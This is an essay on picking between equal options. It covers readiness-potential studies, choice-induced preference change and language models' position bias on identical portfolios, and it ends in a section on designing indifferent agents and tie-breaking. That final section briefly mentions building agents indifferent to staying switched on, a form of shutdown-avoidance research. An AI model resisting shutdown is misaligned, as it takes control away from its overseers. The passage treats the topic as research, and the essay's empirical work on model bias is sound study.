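Maoz and colleagues found a clear readiness potential in the half second before the key press when people were picking, but no reliable one when they were choosing. The build-up was individually significant before picks in 14 of the 18 subjects and before choices in only 5. People took longer to choose than to pick, but this doesn't seem to explain the difference. It remained when Maoz and colleagues compared each subject's faster choices with their slower picks, which took almost as long.

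It is less certain that the potential was completely absent before choices. The main analysis couldn't distinguish a small potential from none. A second analysis, which measured the voltage from a different starting point, gave a Bayes factor of 0.332, meaning the data were about three times as likely if there was no potential as if there was one. This only just meets the usual standard for evidence of absence, and Maoz and colleagues acknowledge that the potential may have been much weaker rather than absent.

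The potential was also missing before choices between organisations rated one point apart. People making these close choices were slower and less consistent, but their brain activity looked like that of people with a strong preference. However, the experiment never asked anyone to give $1,000 to one of two organisations they had rated equally. Its results are evidence about ties like the one between identical cans, but not about ties between two attractive bookshops, where someone may compare the options carefully before finding that neither is better.

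### A weak push and a noisy threshold

*An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement* (Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene, 2012) explains why a readiness potential might precede picks. The subjects did a version of Libet's task in which they watched a dot circle a clock face, waited for one full three-second turn, and then pressed a button whenever they liked, without planning when. Nobody waited longer than 30 seconds.

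The model resembles the drift-diffusion model, but it has only one boundary and activity leaks away as it accumulates. In each small step of time Δt, the activity *x* changes as follows:

change in *x* = (*I* − *kx*)Δt + *c*ξ√Δt

Here *I* is a constant push towards moving, *k* is the rate of the leak, ξ is a random number drawn from a bell curve, and *c* is the size of the noise. The person moves when *x* first reaches a threshold. Schurger and colleagues set *c* at 0.1 and got the best fit to the waiting times with *I* at 0.11, *k* at 0.5 and the threshold at 0.298.

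Without noise, *x* would rise to *I*/*k*, or 0.22, where the leak cancels the push. This is below the threshold, so the person would never move. Noise makes *x* wander above and below 0.22, typically by about 0.1. The threshold is only 0.078 above 0.22, so a fluctuation soon carries *x* over it. The table shows the equation's results for weaker and stronger pushes.

| Push (*I*) | Level that *x* approaches without noise | Time to move without noise | Average time to move with noise |
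|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Never | Nearly 3 minutes |
| 0.11 (published value) | 0.22 | Never | About 6 seconds |
| 0.22 | 0.44 | 2.3 seconds | About 2 seconds |

At the published value, the push makes the person likely to move within seconds, and noise sets the exact moment. If the push were twice as strong, she would move at nearly the same time even without noise.

The model also explains why the average recording shows a gradual build-up even if nobody was preparing to move. Suppose someone takes the week before each of a river's floods and averages the water levels day by day. The average will rise towards the flood, because the river was always high at the end of those weeks and water levels change gradually. In many other weeks the river rose and fell again without flooding, but those weeks aren't in the average. In the same way, researchers who average the voltage before each movement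 leave out the fluctuations that didn't lead to one. With the values that fitted the waiting times, the model also closely reproduced the shape of the readiness potential.

Schurger and colleagues tested the idea by playing clicks at random moments and asking subjects to press the button as soon as they heard one. The voltage was more negative before the fastest third of responses than before the slowest third, even in the half second before the click. Subjects could not predict the clicks, so they probably responded faster on some trials because their activity happened to be close to the threshold.

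Schurger and colleagues say that this doesn't prove that the readiness potential comes from spontaneous fluctuations. Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, consider the evidence for the role of noise still indirect. The original model also doesn't predict a finding in Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*. People waiting for a target could skip ahead when they liked, and their brain activity varied less from trial to trial as they got closer to skipping. The model can reproduce this only if the noise shrinks before the action, which suggests that a more orderly process is also involved.

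### Whether the push is the goal of deciding

Schurger and colleagues call the push *urgency*. Subjects knew they were supposed to press the button at some point in every trial, and Schurger and colleagues propose that they did so by moving their brain activity closer to the threshold and letting a fluctuation carry it across. If so, the push is a good candidate for the physical form of the goal of deciding, because it gets the person to act in reasonable time without favouring any particular moment.

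As with a falling boundary, this effect alone doesn't show that the push serves a goal. If the push does serve one, it should disappear when the experimenter tells the subject to sit still. It presumably would, but the model doesn't show this because it treats the push as constant. The results of the experiment with clicks are mixed. Some subjects started pressing earlier once a click could interrupt them, so the push seems to have changed with the situation, but the experimenters had told them that it wasn't a race.

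The model explains when a person moves but not which option she takes, because the task allowed only one action, pressing a button with the thumb. Schurger and colleagues suggest that fluctuations might also tip someone who is a little hungry and a little thirsty towards either a muffin or a cup of coffee. Maoz and colleagues developed this idea into a model in which each option has its own accumulator, and the first accumulator to reach a threshold of 0.3 determines which option the person takes.

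When people picked between keys for organisations with very different ratings, the best-fitting pushes were 0.24 towards the key for the preferred organisation and 0.21 towards the other. Without noise, the accumulator for the preferred organisation would always reach the threshold first, after about two seconds. But with noise of 0.22, one of the accumulators usually reached it sooner, and this was almost as likely to be the one for the less attractive organisation as the one for the preferred organisation. When people chose between such organisations, the pushes were 0.23 and 0.06, and the noise was only 0.08. Without noise, the accumulator for the less attractive organisation would never have reached the threshold.

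This model fits people's selections well, but it gives weaker support for two separate mechanisms. Maoz and colleagues assume that one pair of accumulators determines choices and another pair, in the area beneath the electrode, determines picks. They also assume that the second pair has no threshold when people are choosing. With these assumptions, the model could hardly have predicted a normal readiness potential before choices. They acknowledge that other models might also explain the results.

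### Results that point the other way

A larger experiment found the opposite. In *A multi-measurement study of the relation between deliberation and volition* (Pech, Caspar and colleagues, 2025), 50 people selected one of two options by squeezing a handgrip in the left or right hand. In some trials, one option earned more money than the other, and in others neither earned anything. The team, which included Maoz, expected the readiness potential to be the same or weaker when there was money to earn, but it was stronger. How hard the options were to compare made little difference.

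Pech and colleagues also list three earlier experiments that found no significant difference. Verbaarschot and colleagues (2019) compared people trying to save a cartoon whale with people playing a similar game without a goal. In *Prevalence of a Late Readiness Potential During a Deliberate Decision-Making*, Blignaut asked people for moral judgements and falsely told some of them that courts would use their answers. Nann and colleagues (2019) compared a 192-metre bungee jump with a one-metre jump.

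The potential may have been stronger because people squeezed harder when they could earn money, since other research has found larger readiness potentials before more effortful movements. The experiments also compared different things. Maoz and colleagues varied whether it mattered *which* option people took, but even in the trials they called arbitrary, subjects had to press a key for the organisations to have a chance of a donation. Pech and colleagues also varied whether it mattered that people took an option at all, because subjects in their arbitrary trials had nothing to gain from either one. Buridan's donkey is closer to the pickers in Maoz and colleagues' experiment, because it needs to eat from one of the bales.

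More recent evidence suggests that people may use much the same process for different kinds of decision. Fong, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes*, asked 49 adults to collect coloured balloons for a party. Sometimes they could have either of two colours, and sometimes only one was available. Participants pressed the same key with the same finger as soon as they had decided, and reported the colour afterwards, so preparing to use one hand or the other couldn't affect the comparison.

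Fong and colleagues found that brain signals researchers associate with the accumulation of evidence rose faster before quick decisions than before slow ones but reached a similar level in both cases, as they do when people judge what they see. The size of the signals didn't reliably differ between free and forced decisions. This fits a single process driven by preferences when people have them and mostly by noise when they don't. But the study didn't separate people who preferred one colour from those who had no preference, so it is only indirect evidence about picking.

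### Changing direction during a pick

Even if noise or a slight bias settles a pick, the first lean towards an option does not always decide it. In *Evidence of change of intention in picking situations*, Furstenberg, Breska and colleagues (2015) showed people a cue that biased them towards moving one way. Brain and muscle recordings showed that they began preparing to move that way, but sometimes they moved the other way, even when they were free to go either way and had no reason to prefer one.

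Furstenberg and colleagues call this "picking deliberation". *Effect of Aging on Change of Intention* points out that it is a problem for any model that treats a decision as a single, irreversible crossing of a threshold. It also complicates Leibniz's picture of small perceptions that incline the walker to one side. Furstenberg's seminar abstract, *Change of mind in rapid free-choice picking scenarios*, discusses the suggestion that a person's reasons can be balanced between options when her neurons are not. The experiment supports the idea that such neural imbalances exist but shows that one of them needn't determine the outcome. A follower of Leibniz could answer that a second imbalance must have overcome the first.

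"Deliberation" may be too strong a word, though. A person who starts to move left and ends up going right needn't have considered anything in between, and she still had no reason to go right. The recordings do show that her pick can change after she has started preparing to act.

### Whether people come to like what they picked

Picking and choosing might also have different after-effects. Psychologists have long reported that people like an option more after choosing it and like the rejected one less. In the standard experiment, people rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The gap between the ratings of those two items tends to widen.

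In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that ratings of two options can move apart after a choice even if nobody's liking changes. *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory* explains that ratings are noisy and that a choice gives further information about what someone likes. Suppose a woman rates two posters 5 out of 10, but her true liking is 6 for one and 4 for the other. She chooses the one she likes more. When she rates them again, the same errors are unlikely to recur, so on average she will rate them 6 and 4. Her ratings are now 2 points apart, but she likes both posters as much as before.

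Chen and Risen tested this by having some people rate the items twice before choosing. The second ratings still moved apart in favour of the item people later chose, although the choice couldn't have affected them yet. The ratings moved about as far apart as in the standard order, which suggested that choosing itself had little or no effect.

The objection is much stronger for near-ties than for ties. If the woman always chooses the poster she really prefers, the ratings move apart by 2 points on average. If she does so 75 per cent of the time, they move apart by only 1 point, because her mistakes cancel some of the difference. If she picks at random, they don't move apart at all. According to *When Flexibility Is Stable*, the psychologists Brad Sagarin and John Skowronski made this point formally in reply to Chen and Risen. But equal ratings don't prove that the woman is indifferent, so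 an experimenter can't assume that her selections are random.

Tali Sharot and colleagues avoided the difficulty in 2010 by making sure that preferences couldn't guide the selection. In their experiment, as *I Choose, Therefore I Like* describes it, people believed they were choosing between options shown too briefly to see consciously, but the options shown were dummies. They then learned what they had supposedly chosen, and later rated it higher than before. When they believed a computer had made the selection, their ratings didn't rise in this way. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* also reports that arbitrary selection affected how much people liked faces. Risen and Chen accepted blind selection as a valid way to answer their objection.

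*Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* describes an experiment in which four-year-olds selected objects without knowing what they were, and another in which monkeys seemed to select an object that the experimenter had already assigned to them. The review treats this as an elegant answer to the statistical objection but says that other flaws make the results hard to interpret.

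Sharot's result is good evidence that selecting an option can change how much someone likes it, even if no preference guided the selection. It is weaker evidence about picking, because the subjects thought they had selected what they liked. A shopper who takes one of several identical cans has no such belief. Perhaps people come to like an option more because they think they chose it for a reason. If so, someone who knows that she picked might not like it any better.

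Some changes in liking don't depend on selecting anything. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* mentions the *endowment effect*, in which people given an object at random ask more for it than others will pay. So even if the shopper liked her can better once it was in her basket, this wouldn't show that she had chosen it. It is also unclear how long such effects last. In the paper's experiment, researchers secretly swapped the faces people had chosen, and no differences in attractiveness ratings remained after two weeks. A study by Sharot and colleagues, however, suggested that changes could last over two years.

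If picking does increase liking, an arbitrary selection could turn a tie into a real preference. Suppose a diner picks one of two restaurants that she values at 10 each and afterwards values it at 10.2. Before, she would have gone to the other restaurant for a discount worth 0.1, but now she will turn it down. An observer who sees her return to the restaurant she picked could correctly infer that she prefers it now, but not that she preferred it before she picked it.

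### What a neural difference would show

Even if further experiments confirmed that a readiness potential precedes picks but not choices, this wouldn't settle whether picking is a kind of choice, any more than tracing the shopper's reach to a random fluctuation would. Walking and running also involve different patterns of muscle activity, but both are ways of getting somewhere on foot. Similar brain activity wouldn't settle the question either. Maoz and colleagues found no difference between picks and choices in a later signal that reflects preparation to move a particular hand, but this shows only that people move their fingers in much the same way whether or not they have a good reason.

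The readiness potential also wouldn't show that people pick unconsciously. In *Probing for intentions*, Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) found that its build-up was unrelated to whether people said they were aware of preparing to move, and concluded that it doesn't mark the start of a conscious intention. Maoz and colleagues likewise say their own experiment provides no positive evidence that consciousness plays a larger part in choosing than in picking.

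Behaviour is more useful than brain recordings for finding out whether someone's reasons affected which option she took. People's ratings strongly predicted which key they pressed when only one organisation could get the money, but hardly predicted it when both could. The recordings are more useful for studying control. Schurger and colleagues compare crossing the threshold to tipping over the first in a row of dominoes, because someone could still remove a later domino before the others reached it. If they are right, a person whose movement began with a random fluctuation may still be able to stop it, and that may be enough for the movement to count as a choice on a looser definition.

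Maoz and colleagues think it makes no sense to praise or blame people for arbitrary decisions. That seems right when the question is which key a subject pressed and both organisations stood to get $500. But if she had let the 20 seconds run out because she couldn't settle on a key, both organisations would have lost their chance at the money, and they would have had good reason to blame her.

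## What language models do when options are equal

Researchers who study picking in people have to infer the process from brain recordings and response times. With a language model, they can often observe it more directly, because the model scores every possible answer before a program selects one, and anyone with a copy of the model can read those scores.

### From scores to a selection

A language model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. If the prompt ends with "I choose Option", the tokens A and B should score far higher than the rest. A rule called *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities, and the program draws a token at random with those probabilities. If only A and B have a realistic chance, the rule is:

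probability of A = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B) / temperature))

The *temperature* setting controls how much a lead in score matters. A lead of 1 point gives A a 73 per cent chance at a temperature of 1, 88 per cent at 0.5 and 62 per cent at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the higher-scoring option's chance approaches 100 per cent, however small its lead. If the scores are equal, each option has a 50 per cent chance at any temperature above zero. So a model with no preference between two options, and no bias towards a label or a position in the list, would split evenly between them.

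Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that this rule gives the same probabilities as adding random noise from a particular distribution to each score and picking the highest total. The rule is therefore a random utility model, like the ones economists fit to people. Economists have to infer both the utilities and the noise when they study people, but they can read a language model's scores directly, and someone has set the amount of noise.

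### Two identical portfolios

Buchanan and Foster tested 12 models from six developers on choices between investment portfolios. Each prompt presented a menu of two portfolios, A and B, with the expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk) of each. The model had to answer with one letter and no reasoning. In 170 of the menus, A and B were the same portfolio.

For seven models with public weights, Buchanan and Foster read the scores directly. They put each of these menus to the OpenAI and Anthropic models 20 times, and used the probabilities that Google's service reports for its model. They then calculated a *reflexivity index* for each menu:

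index = 1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B))

The index is 1 for an even split and 0 for a model that always selects the same letter. A model that selects A 90 per cent of the time scores 0.2. The table shows each model's average index.

| Model | Reflexivity index | Average share of the favoured letter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 58% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 87% |
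| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 96% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 96% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.014 | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | Over 99% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | Over 99% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.001 | Over 99% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | 100% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 100% |

Sampling noise can't explain scores as low as GPT-4o's 0.009. A perfectly fair model would average about 0.82 on menus it was given 20 times, because 20 fair draws rarely split exactly ten and ten.

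The index depends on the wording of the prompt. When Buchanan and Foster laid out the same menus as a compact table, Ministral's index rose from 0.088 to 0.725. When they rephrased the question more neutrally, Gemma 2's index fell from 0.797 to 0.173. Qwen 3 14B and Gemma 4 stayed close to zero with all three wordings.

Six of the seven models with public weights leaned towards the first option, and Gemma 4 leaned towards the second. Because A always came first, the test can't separate a preference for the letter from a preference for the position. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 finding that the letter matters more in multiple-choice tests. In one set of 1,000 questions with evenly distributed answers, LLaMA-30B selected A 35 per cent of the time and D only 16 per cent. But Buchanan and Foster tried random tokens as labels and found no meaningful difference,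 so for their portfolios, position in the list probably matters as well.

### Whether the habit matters when the options differ

Buchanan and Foster say in the main text of their paper that this bias has no economic consequence, because the models show it only when the portfolios are identical and the investor gets the same portfolio either way. An appendix contradicts this.

In the appendix, each of the seven models with public weights was given three kinds of menu, 180 of each kind, in both orders. If a model picked the same slot both times, position had determined its choice. It had then picked a different portfolio each time, so one of its picks must have been the portfolio that its own scores, once corrected for position, ranked lower.

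| Type of menu | Slot decides | Lower-ranked portfolio taken |
|---|---|---|
| One portfolio has a higher return and less risk | 0% | 0% |
| One portfolio has a higher return but more risk | 14% | 7% |
| The fitted utility formula values both equally | 42% | 21% |

So the bias does no harm when one portfolio is plainly better, but it isn't confined to identical portfolios. The third row also contains few true ties. The formula treated the portfolios on those menus as tied, but the models usually favoured one. The models' corrected scores differed by 1.8 points on average, enough for an unbiased model to choose the higher-scoring portfolio 86 per cent of the time.

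A portfolio's slot can matter even in a model with a good reflexivity index. Across menus of different portfolios, the first slot added 0.17 points to the score in Llama 3.1 8B, the model with the best index. An extra percentage point of expected return added only about 0.04 points, so coming first had roughly the same effect as 4.5 percentage points of return. In Gemma 4, which had an index of zero, coming second had the same effect as about 0.4 percentage points. Llama splits identical portfolios fairly evenly partly because nothing on the menu changes its scores much.

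*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of AI shopping agents, found that when prices were equal, every model almost always chose the first product listed. If two shops sell the same headphones at the same price, the shopper loses nothing, but the shop listed second loses nearly all its sales through these agents. Young suffers the same unfairness when employers settle ties by alphabetical order.

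### How an average can hide a slot habit

Testers often try to remove position bias by showing a model the options in both orders equally often and averaging the answers. Averaging can make a model with a strong position bias look perfectly indifferent between the options.

Suppose the first slot gets a premium of 3 points, and option X is truly 0.5 points better than option Y. At a temperature of 1, the results are:

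| Order | Lead of the first slot | How often X wins |
|---|---|---|
| X first | 3.5 | 97% |
| Y first | 2.5 | 8% |
| Average of the two orders | | 52% |
| No premium for either slot | 0.5 if X is first, −0.5 if Y is first | 62% |

An observer who saw only the average would probably call this a tie. Lowering the temperature makes the preference for X even harder to see. At a temperature of 0.5, X wins 50.3 per cent of the time on average, although an unbiased model would now choose it 73 per cent of the time.

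Correcting the scores before turning them into probabilities avoids the problem. The first slot leads by 3.5 points when X is there and by 2.5 when Y is there. Half the difference between these leads is 0.5, the true gap, and half their sum is 3, the premium. Buchanan and Foster use this correction to estimate attitudes to risk in the models whose scores they could read. They found that the premium varied from menu to menu, but the correction works for any pair whose premium is the same in both orders.

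It is harder to apply when the scores are hidden. In the example, when X is in the first slot, it has a better than even chance of winning all 20 draws, and a perfect record doesn't correspond to any finite lead in score. When that happens, testers need many more draws or have to estimate a single premium from many menus together.

*A Cue's Hidden Price* warns that a 50% share pooled across both presentation orders is not evidence of indifference, because an agent that always takes the first product would produce it too. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) asked two Claude models eight questions of taste, such as which name suits a café. Claude Opus scored only 0.03 on a measure of how extreme its preferences were. The paper does not interpret this score because, without a separate check on position, it could mean either that the model was indifferent or that it always chose the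 same position.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined 27 runs in which models chose between texts. Order alone decided between 8 and 84 per cent of the items in a run, with a median of 40 per cent. The position they favoured also varied. GPT-3.5 chose the second film summary nine times in ten in one run, while Llama 3.1 70B chose the first product description 92 per cent of the time in another. In two runs of the same test on the same day, GPT-3.5 chose the first text 11 per cent of the time and then 49 per cent.

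### Order effects as a way of expressing indifference

Mazeika and colleagues interpret these habits more favourably in *Utility Engineering* (2025), which argues that language models have fairly coherent values. They suggest that a model forced to choose between two options has learned to express indifference by always giving the same letter. GPT-4o, for example, consistently answered A when the trade-off between two goods was intermediate. Averaging the answers over both orders of the options turns "always A" into an even split, which is how their utility models represent indifference. They compared utility models fitted with and without this averaging and took the result as strong evidence for their interpretation.

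The averaging is sensible if the options really are equal, but a fixed advantage for the first slot would produce the same pattern without any indifference. If that advantage is 3 points, the model favours whichever option is first when the two differ by less than 3. As one option gradually improves, the model favours the first slot through a wide middle range before it starts to choose by content. Treating this order effect as indifference would hide a clear preference if the true gap were 2.5, for example. An unbiased model would take the better option 92 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1. A model with the first-slot advantage would take it 69 per cent of the time on average over both orders, and exactly half the time at a temperature close to zero.

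The results for near-equal portfolios support the same conclusion, since the models usually leaned towards one portfolio even though the slot often determined which one they chose. An order effect is therefore good evidence that the gap between two options is smaller than the premium, but not that the options are equal.

"Always A" can also look like a preferential gap. If a model still answers A after B is slightly improved, the small-improvement test seems to rule out a tie. A tester with access to the scores can check whether the improvement narrowed A's lead without reversing it. Adding "no preference" as a third answer would test the theory in *Utility Engineering* more directly. If the habit is how models express indifference, they should give that answer mainly on the questions where they had picked the same slot regardless of which option was in it.

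### Options that can't be compared

Models often fail to report that neither of two options is preferred, even when they can give that answer. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models a person's ranking of individual items and asked which of two bundles that person would prefer. For some pairs, the ranking did not determine the answer because neither bundle was at least as good as the other when compared item by item.

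On almost all of these pairs, all four models favoured the bundle containing the highest-ranked item, even when it held only that item and the other bundle held 20. They rarely mentioned that they were making an assumption. Offering "there is not enough information to decide" as an answer helped on some tasks. On another task, comparing pairs of single items, it led Claude 4.5 Sonnet to give that answer even when the stated preferences settled the question.

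The results show these models using a rule nobody asked for to fill a gap in another person's preferences, but they don't show whether the models' own preferences have gaps. Venugopal (2026), in *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models*, argues that something like this is unavoidable. If the facts in a prompt don't determine an answer, a model that gives one anyway must be using some further criterion, which Venugopal counts as bias if the user didn't supply it. One example is choosing between two students for a scholarship when one has better grades and the other has greater financial need.

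Venugopal defines an unbiased answer as one that doesn't present either option as preferable without support, but the proof makes the much stronger assumption that an unbiased model can't name either option at all. This step is weak because a model could say that the two portfolios are identical and that it drew A at random. That answer is decisive and true, and it doesn't claim that A is better. A random draw would be harder to justify for the scholarship, since the students aren't obviously equal, but Venugopal is right that the model should state its assumptions in that case.

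### Models told to select at random

Many models are bad at choosing at random. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 200 tasks with equivalent options and told them to select at random. They ran each task 50 times at a temperature of 1 and suppressed any reasoning. Their randomness index is the entropy of the answers divided by the highest possible entropy, so an even spread scores 1 and a single repeated answer scores 0. A coin that landed heads 84 per cent of the time would score 0.63.

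On text tasks in English, the models' scores ranged from 0.784 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.111 for Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Claude scored 0.068 on tasks with images. It always favoured one letter in the portfolio test, and it gave the same number every time when asked for a whole number between −10 and 10.

The results of simulated coin tosses depended heavily on the language of the prompt. Claude nearly always produced tails in English and heads in French. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite split evenly in Spanish but gave the same side every time in Chinese. Some smaller imbalances may be chance, since a fair coin tossed 50 times will land heads between 18 and 32 times in about 97 per cent of cases. Kimi's 36 per cent heads in English, or 18 of 50, is just within that range.

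The program added noise to these selections, as a temperature of 1 requires, but the noise made almost no difference because one option's score was so far ahead. By contrast, the people who picked between keys for charities had enough noise in their choices to overwhelm a slight push towards one key.

One image task showed four copies of a rose in a row, the third with a blur too faint for people to notice, similar to Leibniz's small perceptions. Claude chose the third rose in 44 of 50 English trials and all 50 Chinese ones. But models also favour certain positions, and Kimi and Doubao Seed 1.6 mostly chose the second rose in English. Claude's result would be convincing evidence that the blur affected its choice only if Claude followed the blur when it was moved to another rose.

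Zheng and colleagues also report that models that users rate higher tend to be less random, and suggest that training models to be consistent makes them more rigid. That is possible, but the seven models come from seven companies and differ in too many other ways to show whether training is the cause.

### Whether reasoning reduces position bias

All these tests made the models answer immediately. Two papers from 2026 dispute the idea that thinking first would help.

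Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, tested models on multiple-choice questions from a standard test of general knowledge. They put the correct answer in each of the four positions in turn and measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt reduced the gap from 12.1 to 2.7 points in the largest Qwen 3 model and from 8.1 to 1.5 in DeepSeek-V4. The gap stayed at 3.6 in GPT-5.2 and grew slightly in DeepSeek-V3.2. Li and colleagues describe models trained to reason at length as nearly immune to position bias.

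When Buchanan and Foster let four small models reason about the portfolios, the effect of position grew in all four. The table shows how many extra points the first slot added to the score and, in brackets, the approximate change in expected return that would have the same effect.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 (4.5 percentage points) | 2.63 (14 points) |
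| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 (3.9) | 1.52 (6.4) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 (2.9) | 2.13 (8.2) |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.30 (1.0) | −1.14 (−1.9) |

Reasoning increased the influence of position even more than that of expected return, as the figures in brackets show. This comparison is needed because reasoning made all four models respond more strongly to the portfolios themselves, so a larger premium in points might have meant nothing by itself. In Qwen 3 8B, reasoning also switched the favoured slot from the first to the second.

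The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of question. When a question has a correct answer, a model can find it by reasoning and favor it strongly enough to outweigh any position effect. When two portfolios differ only in how they trade return against risk, further reasoning may have nothing to find, and a model that has begun to argue for one of them may just become more committed to it. Qwen 3 8B was tested in both experiments, and step-by-step reasoning reduced its position effect from 6.6 to 5.0 points on the knowledge questions but increased it on the portfolios. Li and colleagues' finding is therefore weak evidence about ties.

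Training removed the habit more effectively. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to follow a chosen attitude to risk and penalised it for scoring identical portfolios differently. Its reflexivity index rose from 0.836 to 0.994 for a nearly risk-neutral target and 0.987 for a more cautious one. Without the penalty, the nearly risk-neutral version scored only 0.606, so teaching a model what to value doesn't automatically teach it to treat equal options equally. They tested the trained models only on portfolios.

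### Picking, a hidden preference or neither

Many models favour an option for its position even when the other option is better. On 14 per cent of the menus that traded return against risk, position overrode a difference that appeared in the model's own scores. These models act as if they value the position itself and will give up some quality to get it. They differ in this from the shopper who always takes the left-hand can, because she uses her habit only to break ties and would drop it if the other can were even slightly better. The difference is hidden when a model chooses between two identical portfolios, since always taking the first one looks the same as her habit.

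But in some models the preference for the first slot varies in strength between menus, when it should be about the same on all of them. In Qwen 3 14B, coming first added about 1.4 points to the score when the portfolios differed. To produce an index of 0.001 on identical portfolios, coming first must have added more than 7 points on average. So this model seems to have a mild bias toward the first slot on every menu, plus something close to a default rule when the options are the same. Gemma 2 shows no such jump.

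The habit of favouring one position also changes too easily to be much of a preference. A new layout can nearly remove it, and a different language can reverse it. If someone wanted the first of two things because it was first, asking her in French shouldn't make her want the second. An option's position is more like shop lighting that makes a shopper more likely to pick up one can, though she wouldn't count the lighting as a reason to prefer it.

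Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser's definition of picking allows for such causes. It requires indifference between the options, and a model is indifferent between identical portfolios if its corrected scores are enough to establish what it prefers. The definition also requires the model to prefer having one of them to having neither, and it is less clear that this holds, at least when the answer is a single letter. The model performs a fixed number of calculations and the program then draws a token, so an answer appears even if the model has no goal of deciding in time. The closest equivalent to Buridan's ass starving between the bales is an answer that isn't one of the options, and Llama 3.1 70B gave about a quarter of its probability to tokens other than A and B.

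These models therefore "pick" between identical options only in a limited sense. When the options differ but their position still determines which one the model selects, "bias" is a better word.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to the most capable systems. Apart from four small models that they allowed to reason, Buchanan and Foster tested only models that answer without extended reasoning. All were available in June 2026, and both of OpenAI's dated from 2024. Li and colleagues tested models that reason at length, but on questions with a correct answer. These experiments don't cover large reasoning models facing an exact tie, or any flagship model released since the summer of 2026.

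## Predicting artificial agents that are built to be indifferent

Nobody designed those language models to be indifferent between two portfolios or told them to favour the first, but some researchers do want to build indifferent agents, usually so that an agent won't struggle to bring about one outcome, such as staying switched on. Predicting what such an agent will do requires knowing more than what it values.

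### What a utility function leaves open

Suppose a program is written to take the act with the highest value, and acts A and B both have a value of 3, the highest available. Either act fits the instructions, but the program will take one of them because the programmer has added a tie-breaking rule or the programming language supplies one. Many standard functions for finding the largest number in a list return the first one if several tie for largest. A programmer who never thought about ties may therefore have adopted the rule "take the first listed" without knowing it.

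The table adds a worse act, C, which is worth 2, and compares four agents that see the acts in alphabetical order.

| Rule | A (worth 3) | B (worth 3) | C (worth 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First listed among the best | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Random among the best | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Softmax, temperature 1 | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| Softmax, temperature 0.1 | 50% | 50% | 0.002% |

All four agents have the same utility function, but each also responds to something the function leaves out. If A and B swap places in the list, the first agent switches to B. If the list contains B twice, perhaps because two routes lead to the same place, the second agent takes A only a third of the time. Multiplying every value by 10 makes the third agent behave exactly like the fourth, although decision theorists would say the new values describe the same preferences.

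Rounding can also break a tie. Most programs store decimals such as 0.1 and 0.2 as close approximations, and their sum comes out slightly higher than the stored value of 0.3. An agent that adds up an act's value from two parts may therefore score it higher than an equally good act, by less than a quadrillionth. An exact maximiser will then take that act every time.

### When someone else depends on the tie-break

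An agent may be indifferent between two acts when someone else cares a great deal which one it takes. Suppose the agent gets 3 from either A or B, while its principal, the person it works for, gains 5 if it takes A and loses 20 if it takes B. The principal can offer a bonus that makes A worth 0.01 more to the agent. The table shows the principal's average result, excluding the cost of the bonus.

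| How the agent selects | No bonus | Bonus of 0.01 for A |
|---|---|---|
| Exact maximiser, ties go the principal's way | 5 | 5 |
| Exact maximiser, ties go against her | −20 | 5 |
| Exact maximiser, ties broken at random | −7.5 | 5 |
| Softmax, temperature 1 | −7.5 | −7.4 |

With the bonus, any exact maximiser takes A, so the principal no longer needs to know how it breaks ties. For the softmax agent, a lead of 0.01 raises the chance of taking A only from 50 to 50.25 per cent. The principal breaks even when that chance reaches 80 per cent, which takes a bonus of about 1.4. If she has to pay the bonus herself whenever the agent takes A, her best offer is about 3. The agent then takes A 95 per cent of the time, and her average payoff is slightly less than 1.

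If she knows the agent takes the first act listed, and she writes the list, she can put A first and get 5 without any bonus. But if a rival writes the list, he can put B first. Random tie-breaking protects her against the rival, but she loses 7.5 on average.

Game theorists deal with the same problem in *Stackelberg games*, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it and responds. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (2018) describes the two usual assumptions about ties: the follower breaks them in the leader's favour in a *strong* Stackelberg equilibrium and against the leader in a *weak* one. In the principal's game without a bonus, the principal's predicted payoff is 5 under the strong assumption and −20 under the weak one.

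The same paper says that ties recur in security games, in which a defender protects several targets and an attacker picks one. Suppose a guard divides her nights between a bank and a museum. A thief knows how often she is at each but not where she will be tonight. He gets 10 from an unguarded bank, 5 from an unguarded museum and nothing from a guarded building. The owner of both buildings loses 4 if the thief robs the bank and 20 if he robs the museum.

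| Share of nights at the bank | Thief's average at the bank | Thief's average at the museum | Owner's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 3 | 1.6 |
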